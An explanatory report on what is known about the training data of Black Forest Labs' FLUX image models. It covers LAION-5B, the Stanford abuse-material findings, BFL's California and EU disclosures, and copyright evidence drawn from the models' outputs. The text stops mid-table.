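# The training data of Black Forest Labs' FLUX models and the copyright questions about it

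## What data did FLUX's founders use for Stable Diffusion, and what was found in it?

Black Forest Labs (BFL), a company in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco, develops FLUX, a family of AI models that produce images from written descriptions. It launched on 1 August 2024 with FLUX.1, followed by FLUX.2 in November 2025 and FLUX 3, which also produces video and audio, in July 2026. Germany Trade & Invest, the German government's investment agency, lists ten co-founders, including Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz. All four had worked on the research behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. In its launch announcement, Black Forest Labs (2024) cited that work as the team's credentials but did not mention training data. Stable Diffusion's training data is publicly known in some detail, so it is the best evidence of how these researchers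 worked before FLUX.

### How a text-to-image model learns

A text-to-image model learns from pairs, each consisting of an image and a caption. Stable Diffusion uses a design called latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). One neural network first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a second network, which also receives a numerical encoding of the caption, has to predict the noise. The quantity to minimise is the average of

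‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t the latent after t steps of noising, τ(y) the encoded caption, and ε_θ the network's prediction. The program adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to shrink this error, and repeats the process over many millions of pairs. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and lets the network remove the noise in steps, with the user's text as the guide. The compression network then turns the result back into pixels.

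Training produces a file of numbers that doesn't list the pictures used or where they came from. LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) described Stable Diffusion as billions of images distilled into a few gigabytes. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told Weights & Biases in an interview that the model was two gigabytes, made from a hundred thousand gigabytes of data.

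A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers it learned in training, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. BFL released the weights of two versions of FLUX.1, [dev] and [schnell], and offered a third, [pro], only through a paid service. Anyone who downloads a model can run it and train it further, but cannot read the original training data from the weights. Models sometimes memorise a training image closely enough to produce a near copy, but that copy is evidence about only one image.

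### Who made Stable Diffusion

Björn Ommer's computer vision group, first at Heidelberg and then at LMU Munich, published the latent diffusion method in December 2021. Ommer's four co-authors on the paper all later co-founded BFL. When the paper was published, Esser was already at Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video. Mostaque named him and Rombach as Stable Diffusion's two lead authors. Stability AI provided the servers for the training run, and LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit, provided the index of training images.

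Ommer and Mostaque later disagreed about the credit. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports that Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability was unaware of the work when his group created it. "They jumped on this wagon only later on," he said. Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator alongside the LMU group and Runway. Both statements can be true if Ommer meant the method and Mostaque meant the released model. In LMU's September 2022 announcement, Ommer credited Stability's computing power and "extra training examples" with making the model as strong as it was.

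If Stability did join late, the founders and their professor deserve the credit or blame for the design, not the company that later employed several of them. Responsibility for the data is less clear. BFL's co-founders did not collect the images, and none of them co-wrote the paper on LAION-5B, the image index in question. But at least two of them, Rombach and Esser, knowingly trained on LAION's data and said so publicly. They wrote the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the technical description that accompanies the weights, for CompVis, Ommer's group. The card names them as the developers and lists the LAION subsets they used. Neither the card nor LMU's announcement records who decided to use LAION's data, and Stability also had a stake in it as a sponsor of the dataset.

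Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz later worked at Stability AI. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported their departure in March 2024, and The Decoder reported that the BFL team left Stability that spring.

### How LAION built LAION-5B

LAION released LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion image links with captions, on 31 March 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the index was assembled.

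They started from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around three billion pages roughly every month. Their software searched the code of each page for images with alt text, the short description a website supplies for screen readers or in case the picture fails to load. It saved each image link and its alt text as a candidate pair. About 300 rented machines then downloaded the pictures, and the software discarded alt texts under five characters, files under five kilobytes, and duplicates.

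LAION filtered its image-text pairs mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how well a caption fits an image. The measure, cosine similarity, is near 1 for a close fit and near 0 for an unrelated pair. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and all other pairs that scored at least 0.26. The announcement *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that people chose these thresholds by inspecting test results. The filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion have English captions, 2.26 billion have captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion have text too short or ambiguous to classify.

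A CLIP score measures whether a caption matches its picture, not who owns the picture or the terms of its use. According to the datasheet published with *LAION-5B*, LAION owns the metadata but not the copyright in the images or texts. The datasheet also treats a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit, as consent to crawling, and acknowledges that people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload.

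LAION published the images' links, captions, sizes and similarity scores, but did not keep the images themselves. It also published estimates of how likely each image is to be unsafe (mostly meaning sexual) and how likely it is to have a watermark. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images again, and LAION supplied a tool that could fetch the whole collection in about a week on ten machines. At least two parties therefore copied the images behind Stable Diffusion: LAION, briefly, to filter them, and the model's developers, to train on them.

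Rombach and Esser did not use all of LAION-5B. Their model card lists four successive versions:

| Version | Training steps | Images |
|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | 237,000, then 194,000 | The English subset; then 170 million high-resolution images |
| v1-2 | 515,000, continuing from v1-1 | English images of at least 512 × 512 pixels, with an aesthetic score above 5 and a watermark probability below 0.5 |
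| v1-3 | 195,000, continuing from v1-2 | The same selection as v1-2 |
| v1-4 | 225,000, continuing from v1-2 | A revised selection, also by aesthetic score |

The aesthetic score comes from a small model on top of CLIP that predicts how attractive people would find a picture. Polished work tends to score higher, and much of the polished work on the web is professional, although the score does not measure whether a picture is professional. The watermark filter was not used until v1-2. Beaumont estimated that 6.1% of the English subset carries watermarks, so the pool for the first stage of training included many millions of watermarked images.

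The card also gives the batch size, 2,048 images per step, which limits how much of the data the model could have used. The first 237,000 steps cover about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the English subset. The next 194,000 cover about 397 million, so each high-resolution image came up a little more than twice on average. An image's presence in LAION-5B is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on it, but its presence in the high-resolution selection is much stronger evidence. Rombach and Esser took no extra steps to remove duplicates, and they reported some memorisation of images that occur more than once.

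LAION had warned against commercial use from the beginning. Beaumont's announcement advised against building industrial products on the dataset, and the datasheet says that models should "under no circumstance" be put into production on the uncurated data. Rombach and Esser also described their model as intended for research only, and wrote that adult material made it unfit for product use without further safety measures.

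### The Stanford search for abuse material

LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as well as adult material. In December 2023, David Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which examined the dataset for CSAM. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, an institute that studied the misuse of technology. Others had suspected for some time that the dataset contained CSAM, but nobody had measured it, partly because the law forbids people to search for such images.

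Thiel explained to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) how the researchers got round this. They never viewed the images. They used LAION's own safety scores and keywords to pick out the entries most likely to be abuse images, and passed the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces a picture to a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully examine such material, checked the matches and removed errors. The team then ran a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the entries whose CLIP numbers are closest to those of a confirmed match, and put the hundreds of thousands of new candidates through PhotoDNA. For pictures not in any database, they used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and sent its highest-rated results to the Canadian centre. Finally, they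 compared the exact file fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, or about one link in 5.8 million. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the material came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media. Both counts probably understate what was there when developers first downloaded the data, since about 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were already dead. Thiel estimated that the true total was 30% to 50% higher than what he could analyse, and his gut feeling was that it might be two to five times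 as much.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before the report's official publication, and stressed that it distributes links, not images (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication. LAION had used CLIP and a list of keywords to filter for illegal content before releasing the datasets. Thiel argued that it could have caught every known child abuse image by working with a child-protection organisation during the crawl. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats as early as 2021 that the datasets might contain such material.

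### Re-LAION-5B

On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study, after comparing the dataset with a further list from Thiel and more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It also removed tens of millions of other entries with high unsafe scores and suspicious captions. People who still have the old dataset can delete everything missing from the new one, and the comparison doesn't single out the few dangerous links because most of the removed entries are harmless.

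LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes higher estimates. The claim holds only for material that its partners already knew of. LAION matched exact fingerprints, which miss a known image if someone has resized or recompressed the file. The lists also can't include abuse images that no organisation has yet catalogued, which Thiel's looser estimate was meant to allow for. A fair reading is that the confirmed number is in the low thousands at most and that the real number is unknown.

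FLUX.1 came out four weeks before Re-LAION-5B, so BFL cannot have trained it on that cleaned public release. The release dates don't establish whether BFL used any LAION data.

### What the finding means for the models

Thiel examined a dataset, which doesn't directly show what a model trained on. LAION found that 788 of the 1,714 entries matching Thiel's list were in the English subset, from which the first stage of Stable Diffusion's training drew its images. That stage used only about a fifth of the subset, and some links were dead by then, so nobody can say how many of those images the model trained on, though it would be surprising if the number were zero.

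The effect of the abuse images on outputs is even less certain. Before the study, researchers had assumed that image generators produced abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, is consistent with that explanation. It says the abuse images do not necessarily change the output drastically beyond this ability to combine, but probably have some influence, and that repeated copies of one picture may reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Thorn gives both causes in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), where it rates Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a uniquely high risk. To prevent such outputs, the developers would have had to deal with the legal adult material as well as remove the illegal images. LAION had already scored that material, and Thiel says the early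 models were trained on it.

Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing, where feasible, models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway removed the 1.5 model from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted, but thousands of derivatives were already in circulation. Thiel also said he could do the study only because Stable Diffusion's makers had been open about their data, and that later models often came with less information. He suspected similar problems, to varying degrees, in generators whose data outsiders cannot inspect.

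### Copying, text and data mining, and fair use

Copyright gives an author control over reproduction, and training involves reproduction from the start because the developer has to download the works and store them at least temporarily. Memorisation is relevant to a separate question, whether the finished weights also contain copies. It also matters where the copying takes place. According to Mondaq, Stability disputed in Getty Images v. Stability AI that it had downloaded and stored the images in the UK.

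European Union copyright law has an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly opted out, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. Article 3 gives research organisations a broader permission that rightsholders cannot opt out of. German courts have applied these rules to LAION.

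The United States has no equivalent exception, so developers there rely on fair use, a general defence to infringement. Courts decide each case on its facts, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Neither an author's opt-out nor the fact that a work was free to view online settles the question.

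## What has Black Forest Labs disclosed about FLUX's training data?

BFL launched FLUX.1 without mentioning its training data. A user named pitscher later asked the company to add information about the data to the FLUX.1 [schnell] model card, in a Hugging Face discussion thread titled *Training Data and Carbon Emissions*. The thread shows no reply.

Black Forest Labs gave no more detail about training data when it released FLUX.2 in November 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026), an entry in a database of how open AI models are, records no list of data sources, no datasheet and no training code for FLUX.2 [dev]. The chipmaker NVIDIA also offers a smaller version, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B. NVIDIA's model card, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, lists the data's collection method, labelling method and size as "Undisclosed".

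In 2026 BFL published two statements about its data, one for California and one for the European Union. The law requires both.

### The California disclosure

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026, and requires them to do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The law covers every system released since the start of 2022, which includes every FLUX model.

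Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), last revised on 9 June, is three short paragraphs long. The table compares it with the twelve items in California's *Civil Code section 3111*.

| Required item | BFL's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Categories only: third parties, labelling services and contractors, usage data, synthetic data, BFL's own data |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | General: training, safety work, new capabilities, performance |
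| Number of data points | "Billions of tokens"; no number of images |
| Types of data points | Text and images |
| Whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Nothing |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed them | Partly: some data "privately acquired" |
| Whether they include personal information | Unclear: BFL minimises its collection |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Nothing |
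| Cleaning and processing | Removal of duplicates, "regularization", filters for harmful and illegal content |
| Period of collection | From about 2024, continuing |
| Dates of first use | Nothing |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

The most important gap is that BFL does not say whether its training data includes copyrighted work. A developer only has to state whether any of the data is protected or all of it is in the public domain. Stating that some is protected would not have been an admission of infringement, because almost any large collection of recent photographs contains copyrighted work, licensed or not. On this question, BFL gives only a general assurance that its practices are consistent with applicable law.

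FLUX.1 came out on 1 August 2024, so if BFL began collecting data in January, it had seven months to gather the data for that model. The start date is when BFL began collecting, not when the material was made or first assembled, so BFL could have used a dataset that someone else compiled in 2022. BFL doesn't mention public datasets, but it introduces its list of sources with "including", so the list may be incomplete. The disclosure therefore neither confirms nor rules out the use of LAION-5B.

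BFL also gives one description for the whole FLUX family, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. The June description covers only text and images, and FLUX 3, which BFL also trained on video and audio, came five weeks later.

### The EU public summary for FLUX 3

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and says the summary is meant to help rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. Providers must describe their sources but don't have to list individual works.

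Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the completed summary form for FLUX 3. The provider is the American company Black Forest Labs Inc., and the Freiburg company is its EU representative. BFL dated the summary 1 August 2026, sixteen days after it placed FLUX 3 on the EU market. Under the Commission's notice, a summary is due by the day the model is placed on the market.

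BFL reports more than one billion images, more than one million hours of video, between 10,000 and one million hours of audio, and between one billion and ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. It acquired some of the datasets as late as June 2026. The Commission set the ranges for these amounts, and the highest has no upper limit, so a developer with two billion images reports the same range as one with fifty billion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges. The think tank had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

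BFL's answers about sources are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| User data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic data | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crawling by or for BFL | No | No | No | No |

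The user data comes from customers who use FLUX models through BFL's API. BFL writes that it "may have" used their interactions unless they opted out. It doesn't disclose what share of the training data came from any source, and the Commission doesn't require it to.

### One named dataset and the 3% rule

BFL names only one dataset, Egocentric-100K, as an example of the smaller public datasets it used. The company Build AI published Egocentric-100K on Hugging Face under a permissive licence. BFL wrote "N/a" in the field for large public datasets.

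That answer implies a minimum number of datasets, because the Commission counts a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used for any one modality, such as images. If none is large, there must be at least 34, since 33 datasets of at most 3% each could supply only 99% of the data. The minimum applies separately to text, images and video, but a collection of captioned pictures counts towards both text and images, so the same 34 datasets could in principle satisfy all three.

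That is possible for a company that combines many research collections. If the "100K" in Egocentric-100K stands for hours of footage and BFL kept all of it, the public video must exceed 3.3 million hours for the dataset to stay under 3%. The reported total of "more than 1 million hours" doesn't rule that out. But "N/a" could also mean that BFL didn't answer the question, and the rest of the summary doesn't show which it was.

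If it does mean "none", it limits how much LAION data BFL could have used directly. A selection as large as Stable Diffusion's 170 million high-resolution images would stay under 3% only if BFL had used about 5.7 billion public images in all. Smaller selections could still go unlisted, since the Commission counts only the data that remains after filtering. The limit applies only to FLUX 3 and only to data that BFL obtained as a public dataset.

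### Who collected the data that BFL bought?

BFL answered "No" to the question about crawlers, programs that automatically copy material from websites. The question covers crawling by the provider or on its behalf, but not crawling by a data broker that collects material for its own business and later sells the data.

If BFL bought a copy of 100 million photographs that a broker had already gathered from the web, it could truthfully tick "No" and report the purchase under other private datasets. If BFL had hired the broker to gather them, it would have to tick "Yes" and name the top 10% of websites by volume of content (for a small company, the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower). BFL's answer could therefore be true even if FLUX learned from scraped images, as the press has inferred.

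BFL says it acquired these other private datasets through "confidential commercial agreements and data access partnerships", and that the data "is collected consistent with applicable law". The Commission also asks for the nature of the content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted works. BFL doesn't provide this, or say who collected the material or how. These datasets cover text, images and video, so they could account for a large part of the model's training data.

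BFL's answer about licensed data is also vague. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders or their representatives, BFL ticked "Yes" and added that it had "entered into data access agreements". It used nearly the same words for the data that rightsholders had not licensed. The wording doesn't establish whether BFL paid for permission to copy the works in a collection or only for access to it.

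At least some of the data seems to come from identifiable websites. BFL writes that it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding whether to exclude data from certain sites. It can only do that where it knows which site an item came from. BFL describes this check under public datasets and doesn't mention a similar one for the data it bought.

The only reasons BFL gives in the two documents for withholding its suppliers' names are that the agreements are confidential and the mix of data is proprietary. The Commission's rules don't require a reason. To protect trade secrets, they let a provider describe private datasets in general terms, unless the datasets are already publicly known, in which case the provider must name them.

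### Opt-outs and the Code of Practice

The Commission also asks what a provider did to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. BFL answers only that its third-party suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws." It doesn't name any measure, supplier or opt-out standard such as robots.txt.

A photographer who had opted out couldn't tell from BFL's answer whether anyone had checked for the opt-out. BFL also makes its own copies during training, so where EU law applies, a seller's compliance when it collected the pictures doesn't automatically cover what BFL did with them. BFL doesn't state whether it relied on the exception, whereas Adobe wrote that it had not relied on it for the training data of its Firefly Image Model 5.

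BFL says it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists it as a signatory. The Code is voluntary. Its copyright chapter describes ways to meet a separate AI Act duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The commitments on lawful access and opt-outs concern web crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. The chapter has no equivalent measure for datasets bought from others, so a signatory that buys all its web data has to do little to meet those commitments.

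The European Commission says its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies must still provide the public summary whether or not they sign.

### Audio, human labelling and older FLUX images

Some of BFL's answers about audio are hard to reconcile. It describes the audio as partly "open", but the only source it ticked for audio is licensed data, not public datasets. The licensed collections may include openly licensed recordings, or BFL may have reused its description of the images and video, which is worded almost identically.

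BFL describes the audio as sound effects, background noise and speech, and doesn't mention music. FLUX 3 may still have learned from music in video soundtracks, which the Commission counts as video. This is relevant to Poseidon Wave Media's lawsuit, which alleges that BFL trained its video models on ripped copies of 236 recordings and songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs* (2026).

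BFL also ticked "No" for other sources of data, a category in which the Commission includes datasets that a provider has people label. Yet elsewhere in the summary BFL mentions human labelling of images and video. It may have counted this work under private datasets, since each dataset should appear only once.

The synthetic data raises a more serious problem. BFL trained FLUX 3 partly on the output of FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and unreleased internal FLUX models, and that output depends on the pictures those models learned from. If FLUX.1 learned an illustrator's style from unlicensed work, FLUX 3 could learn that style from FLUX.1's output even if BFL never used the illustrator's pictures again. FLUX 3 could also learn an image that FLUX.1 had memorised, though this would be rarer.

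The Commission anticipated this and asks providers to link to any existing summaries for released models that generated the data. For other models, it asks for a general description of their training data where rightsholders need it, partly to stop developers avoiding the rest of the form. BFL names FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 without linking to summaries, and doesn't describe what it trained the internal models on. It says only that it used their output "selectively", for purposes including fine-tuning and safety research.

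### How outside reviewers graded the summary

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, evaluated the summary on 4 August 2026. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) gives it 76.16% for transparency, a B ("Acceptable"), and 59.42% for usefulness, a C ("Marginal"). The transparency score measures how fully and clearly a provider supplied the required information. The usefulness score measures whether the people the information is meant for can find, understand and act on it.

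The weakest section was data processing, which covers opt-outs and illegal content and scored 16.67% for completeness and 21.74% for usefulness. The section on private data scored 36.36% for completeness, and the one on user data scored zero for clarity. In their notes, the reviewers singled out the description of undisclosed private datasets and the limited information on languages and other characteristics of the data.

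BFL still did better on transparency than most of its competitors. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview of 80 summaries, many of them graded, Bria AI is the only maker of image generators with a higher transparency grade than BFL. Midjourney got a D, and OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 got a C+. Adobe's Firefly also got a C+, below FLUX 3, but its B+ for usefulness was well above FLUX 3's grade.

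These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, and are weak evidence of whether the answers are true. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Methodology* that they score each summary on up to 242 weighted questions and assume the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. BFL's single "No" on crawling therefore earned full marks for that section, as did its answers on public datasets, including the "N/a". The reviewers also gave the whole summary 100% for consistency, despite the mismatch over audio.

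### Deadlines for FLUX.1 and FLUX.2

The summary covers only FLUX 3. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market when it began. BFL can therefore wait until August 2027 to publish a summary for the original FLUX.1 models. BFL may leave out information that is no longer available or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but it must state and justify the gaps.

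FLUX.2 has no such grace period. BFL released it in November 2025, so if it counts as a general-purpose model, as AIAL assumes, its summary was due on release. Open-weight models are not exempt. As of 2 December 2026, AIAL listed FLUX.2 [max], [pro], [dev] and [klein] among the models for which it could find no summary. BFL says the Transparency Hub on its website contains "training data summaries", in the plural, so AIAL may have missed one. But the FLUX 3 summary doesn't link to one for FLUX.2, as would be expected if it existed.

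The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, without naming the recipients. The office checks whether a provider has completed the form properly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

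### Filtering for abuse images and other illegal content

BFL has said more about what it removes. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026), the company says it filters training data for several categories of nude and pornographic material and for known CSAM. It gives two reasons: a model can reproduce harmful features it has learned, and it can combine lawful features into an unlawful image. The second risk was already a concern with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

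BFL works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), one of the organisations whose lists LAION used to clean its dataset, to find known abuse images. IWF (2025) announced on 26 March 2025 that BFL had joined as a member and would gain access to its tools. FLUX.1 had been released almost eight months earlier. BFL may have used other filters for that model, but it hasn't described any.

Removing pornography should also catch some abuse images that aren't on any list, though BFL hasn't published how much material its filters removed or missed. Adobe, by comparison, says it runs classifiers over all its visual training content to find CSAM, and combines automated checks with human moderation.

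The figures Black Forest Labs (BFL) published concern the models' output. Cinder, an outside testing company, used nearly 4,000 prompts to try to get the FLUX.2 models and their competitors to produce abuse images and fake intimate images of real people. BFL reports that its models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models, and that further training after the main run reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Filtering the training data had therefore not been enough on its own to prevent these vulnerabilities.

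The Commission's question about illegal content also covers the unauthorised use of copyrighted material. Black Forest Labs' answer for FLUX 3 refers to preprocessing, removal of duplicates and filtering, and links to its Responsible AI Development Policy, but does not mention copyright. The only specific copyright safeguard in the summary is the US list of piracy sites.

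## What do FLUX's outputs show, and what do artists and critics object to?

BFL released FLUX.1 without describing its training data, so journalists looked for clues in its images. Ars Technica tried the model on 2 August 2024, the day after launch, and found that it could generate copyrighted characters. The site reasoned that BFL had probably trained it on an unauthorised scrape of the web, possibly LAION's. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Made by Stable Diffusion Inventors* (2024) repeated the phrase "huge unauthorized image scrape" three days later.

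In mid-August xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added FLUX.1 to its chatbot Grok. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that X users were soon posting pictures of Elmo, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu holding guns. TechCrunch's *Meet Black Forest Labs* (2024) stated that BFL had undoubtedly used copyrighted imagery. BFL did not respond to TechCrunch.

### What a recognisable character proves

TechCrunch's claim is almost certainly true, but it doesn't show whether BFL had permission, since licensed pictures are copyrighted too. The characters alone aren't enough evidence for Ars Technica's claim that BFL used scraped pictures without permission.

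A model that draws Mickey Mouse accurately must have learned from images of him, or from the output of another model that had. Those images could be film stills, fan art, pictures of toys or snapshots from a theme park. A licensed photo library could contain many of them.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) discusses CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture on stated terms. The model still produced recognisable pictures of Spider-Man from prompts as short as "Spider Man", and it could also draw Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper says the training set has no copyrighted imagery of Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm characters, but it also prints items from the dataset labelled as Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse. A photographer can license a snapshot of someone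 in a costume without owning any rights in the character.

The researchers used high guidance settings, which push a model to follow the prompt closely, so an ordinary user might get weaker likenesses. A model can also learn these characters without its developer scraping unlicensed images.

Ars Technica may still have been right about a web scrape. BFL's founders had trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data two years earlier, which is better evidence of scraping than the characters in FLUX's outputs are. But neither piece of evidence shows which dataset BFL used, what permissions it had, or whether it copied any particular work.

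### How researchers look for copies

A near copy of one specific picture would be stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Researchers look for memorisation by prompting a model many times and comparing the results with images it may have learned from. Many use SSCD, a similarity score from a neural network built to detect copied images. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) count an output as memorised if it scores above 0.5, which they describe as the strictest threshold in earlier studies.

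In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to extract training images from Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the images that occurred most often in the training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and treated any group of ten or more nearly identical pictures as a likely copy. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) report in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* that the study found 109 copied images from 350,000 prompts and 175 million pictures, or about one per 3,200 prompts, even though Carlini's team had picked the images that the model was most likely to have memorised.

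Removing duplicate images from training data reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) looks for verbatim copies only in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because such copies are much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. *MemBench* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 2 still reproduced some images after its developers had removed duplicates, perhaps because many different pictures shared a layout. BFL says it removes duplicates too, so FLUX could have learned from a photograph without producing a near copy of it.

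### Has anyone measured memorisation in FLUX?

Researchers have tested FLUX only a little. Kim and No wrote that nobody had yet systematically examined it for memorisation, and ran their own experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Yarkoni and colleagues tested FLUX.1 [schnell] as an addition to their main study of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They were looking for a looser kind of copying, in which a model reproduces a template shared by many training images. Print-on-demand shops paste thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a T-shirt or a rug, so training images from these shops repeat the same background, and sometimes the same person. The researchers collected 108 product phrases from such sites, added patterns such as "Galaxy" or "Floral", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one repeated template. The researchers identified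 67 templates in all and traced many of them to source pictures on the web.

They then tested newer models, including FLUX.1 [schnell], with phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found some memorisation, though less than in older models, and gave examples but no rate for FLUX.

This is the most direct evidence that FLUX.1 learned from pictures that circulate on shopping websites. It doesn't show that the pictures came from LAION, because the same templates appear on many sites and any broad collection of web images would include some of them. BFL could also have bought such a collection. Because the phrases came from tests of Stable Diffusion, the method misses anything that FLUX memorised and the older model did not.

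The lower level of copying is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect different data, better removal of duplicates or a different design. Kim and No traced much of Stable Diffusion 1.4's copying to the way it pads short prompts with repeated end markers, and found that exact copying fell substantially in version 2.1, which pads them differently. FLUX.1 also uses a newer training method, rectified flow (*Demystifying Flux Architecture*, 2025). In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) call memorisation in models of this type "largely underexplored".

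Carlini's team could take prompts from LAION's captions and check the results against LAION's images, but nobody outside BFL can do the same for FLUX because its training set is unknown. *MemBench* and Yarkoni's team instead used reverse image search, which can find a matching picture on the web but can't show where the developer obtained it.

Similarity scores can also mislead without a proper comparison. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) applied an established copying test to 24 small generators that reproduced essentially nothing, and the test flagged ten of them. They recommend comparing a model's output with its training images and with similar images it never saw. If the output is no closer to the training images, the comparison gives no sign of copying. For FLUX, outsiders don't know which images were used in training and which weren't.

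A failure to find copies also proves little. Majhi and Bagchi trained the same small model on collections of different sizes. With 200 training images, 401 of its 500 outputs were copies. With 50,000, they found no copies of the 2,000 training images they checked, although the model had learned from all 50,000. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that an extraction attempt can miss memorised material because the researchers didn't try the right prompts.

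### What the guardrails report measured

In July 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues, mostly from Sony AI, published *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, which measures how often 14 image generators refuse to draw characters, celebrities and logos, and how often they draw them. One table gives FLUX.1 [dev] 0% in every column. Those columns show refusals, so 0% means that the model never declined a request, not that it never drew a protected character.

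The researchers chose 201 subjects and wrote nine prompts for each, 1,809 in total. A third of the prompts named the subject, and the rest only described its appearance. In March 2026 they ran every prompt through each model, generating two images per prompt unless the model refused. They then used another AI model, Qwen3-VL, to check whether each image contained a recognisable character, celebrity or logo. The table shows selected results.

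| Model | Refused | Recognisable character, celebrity or logo |
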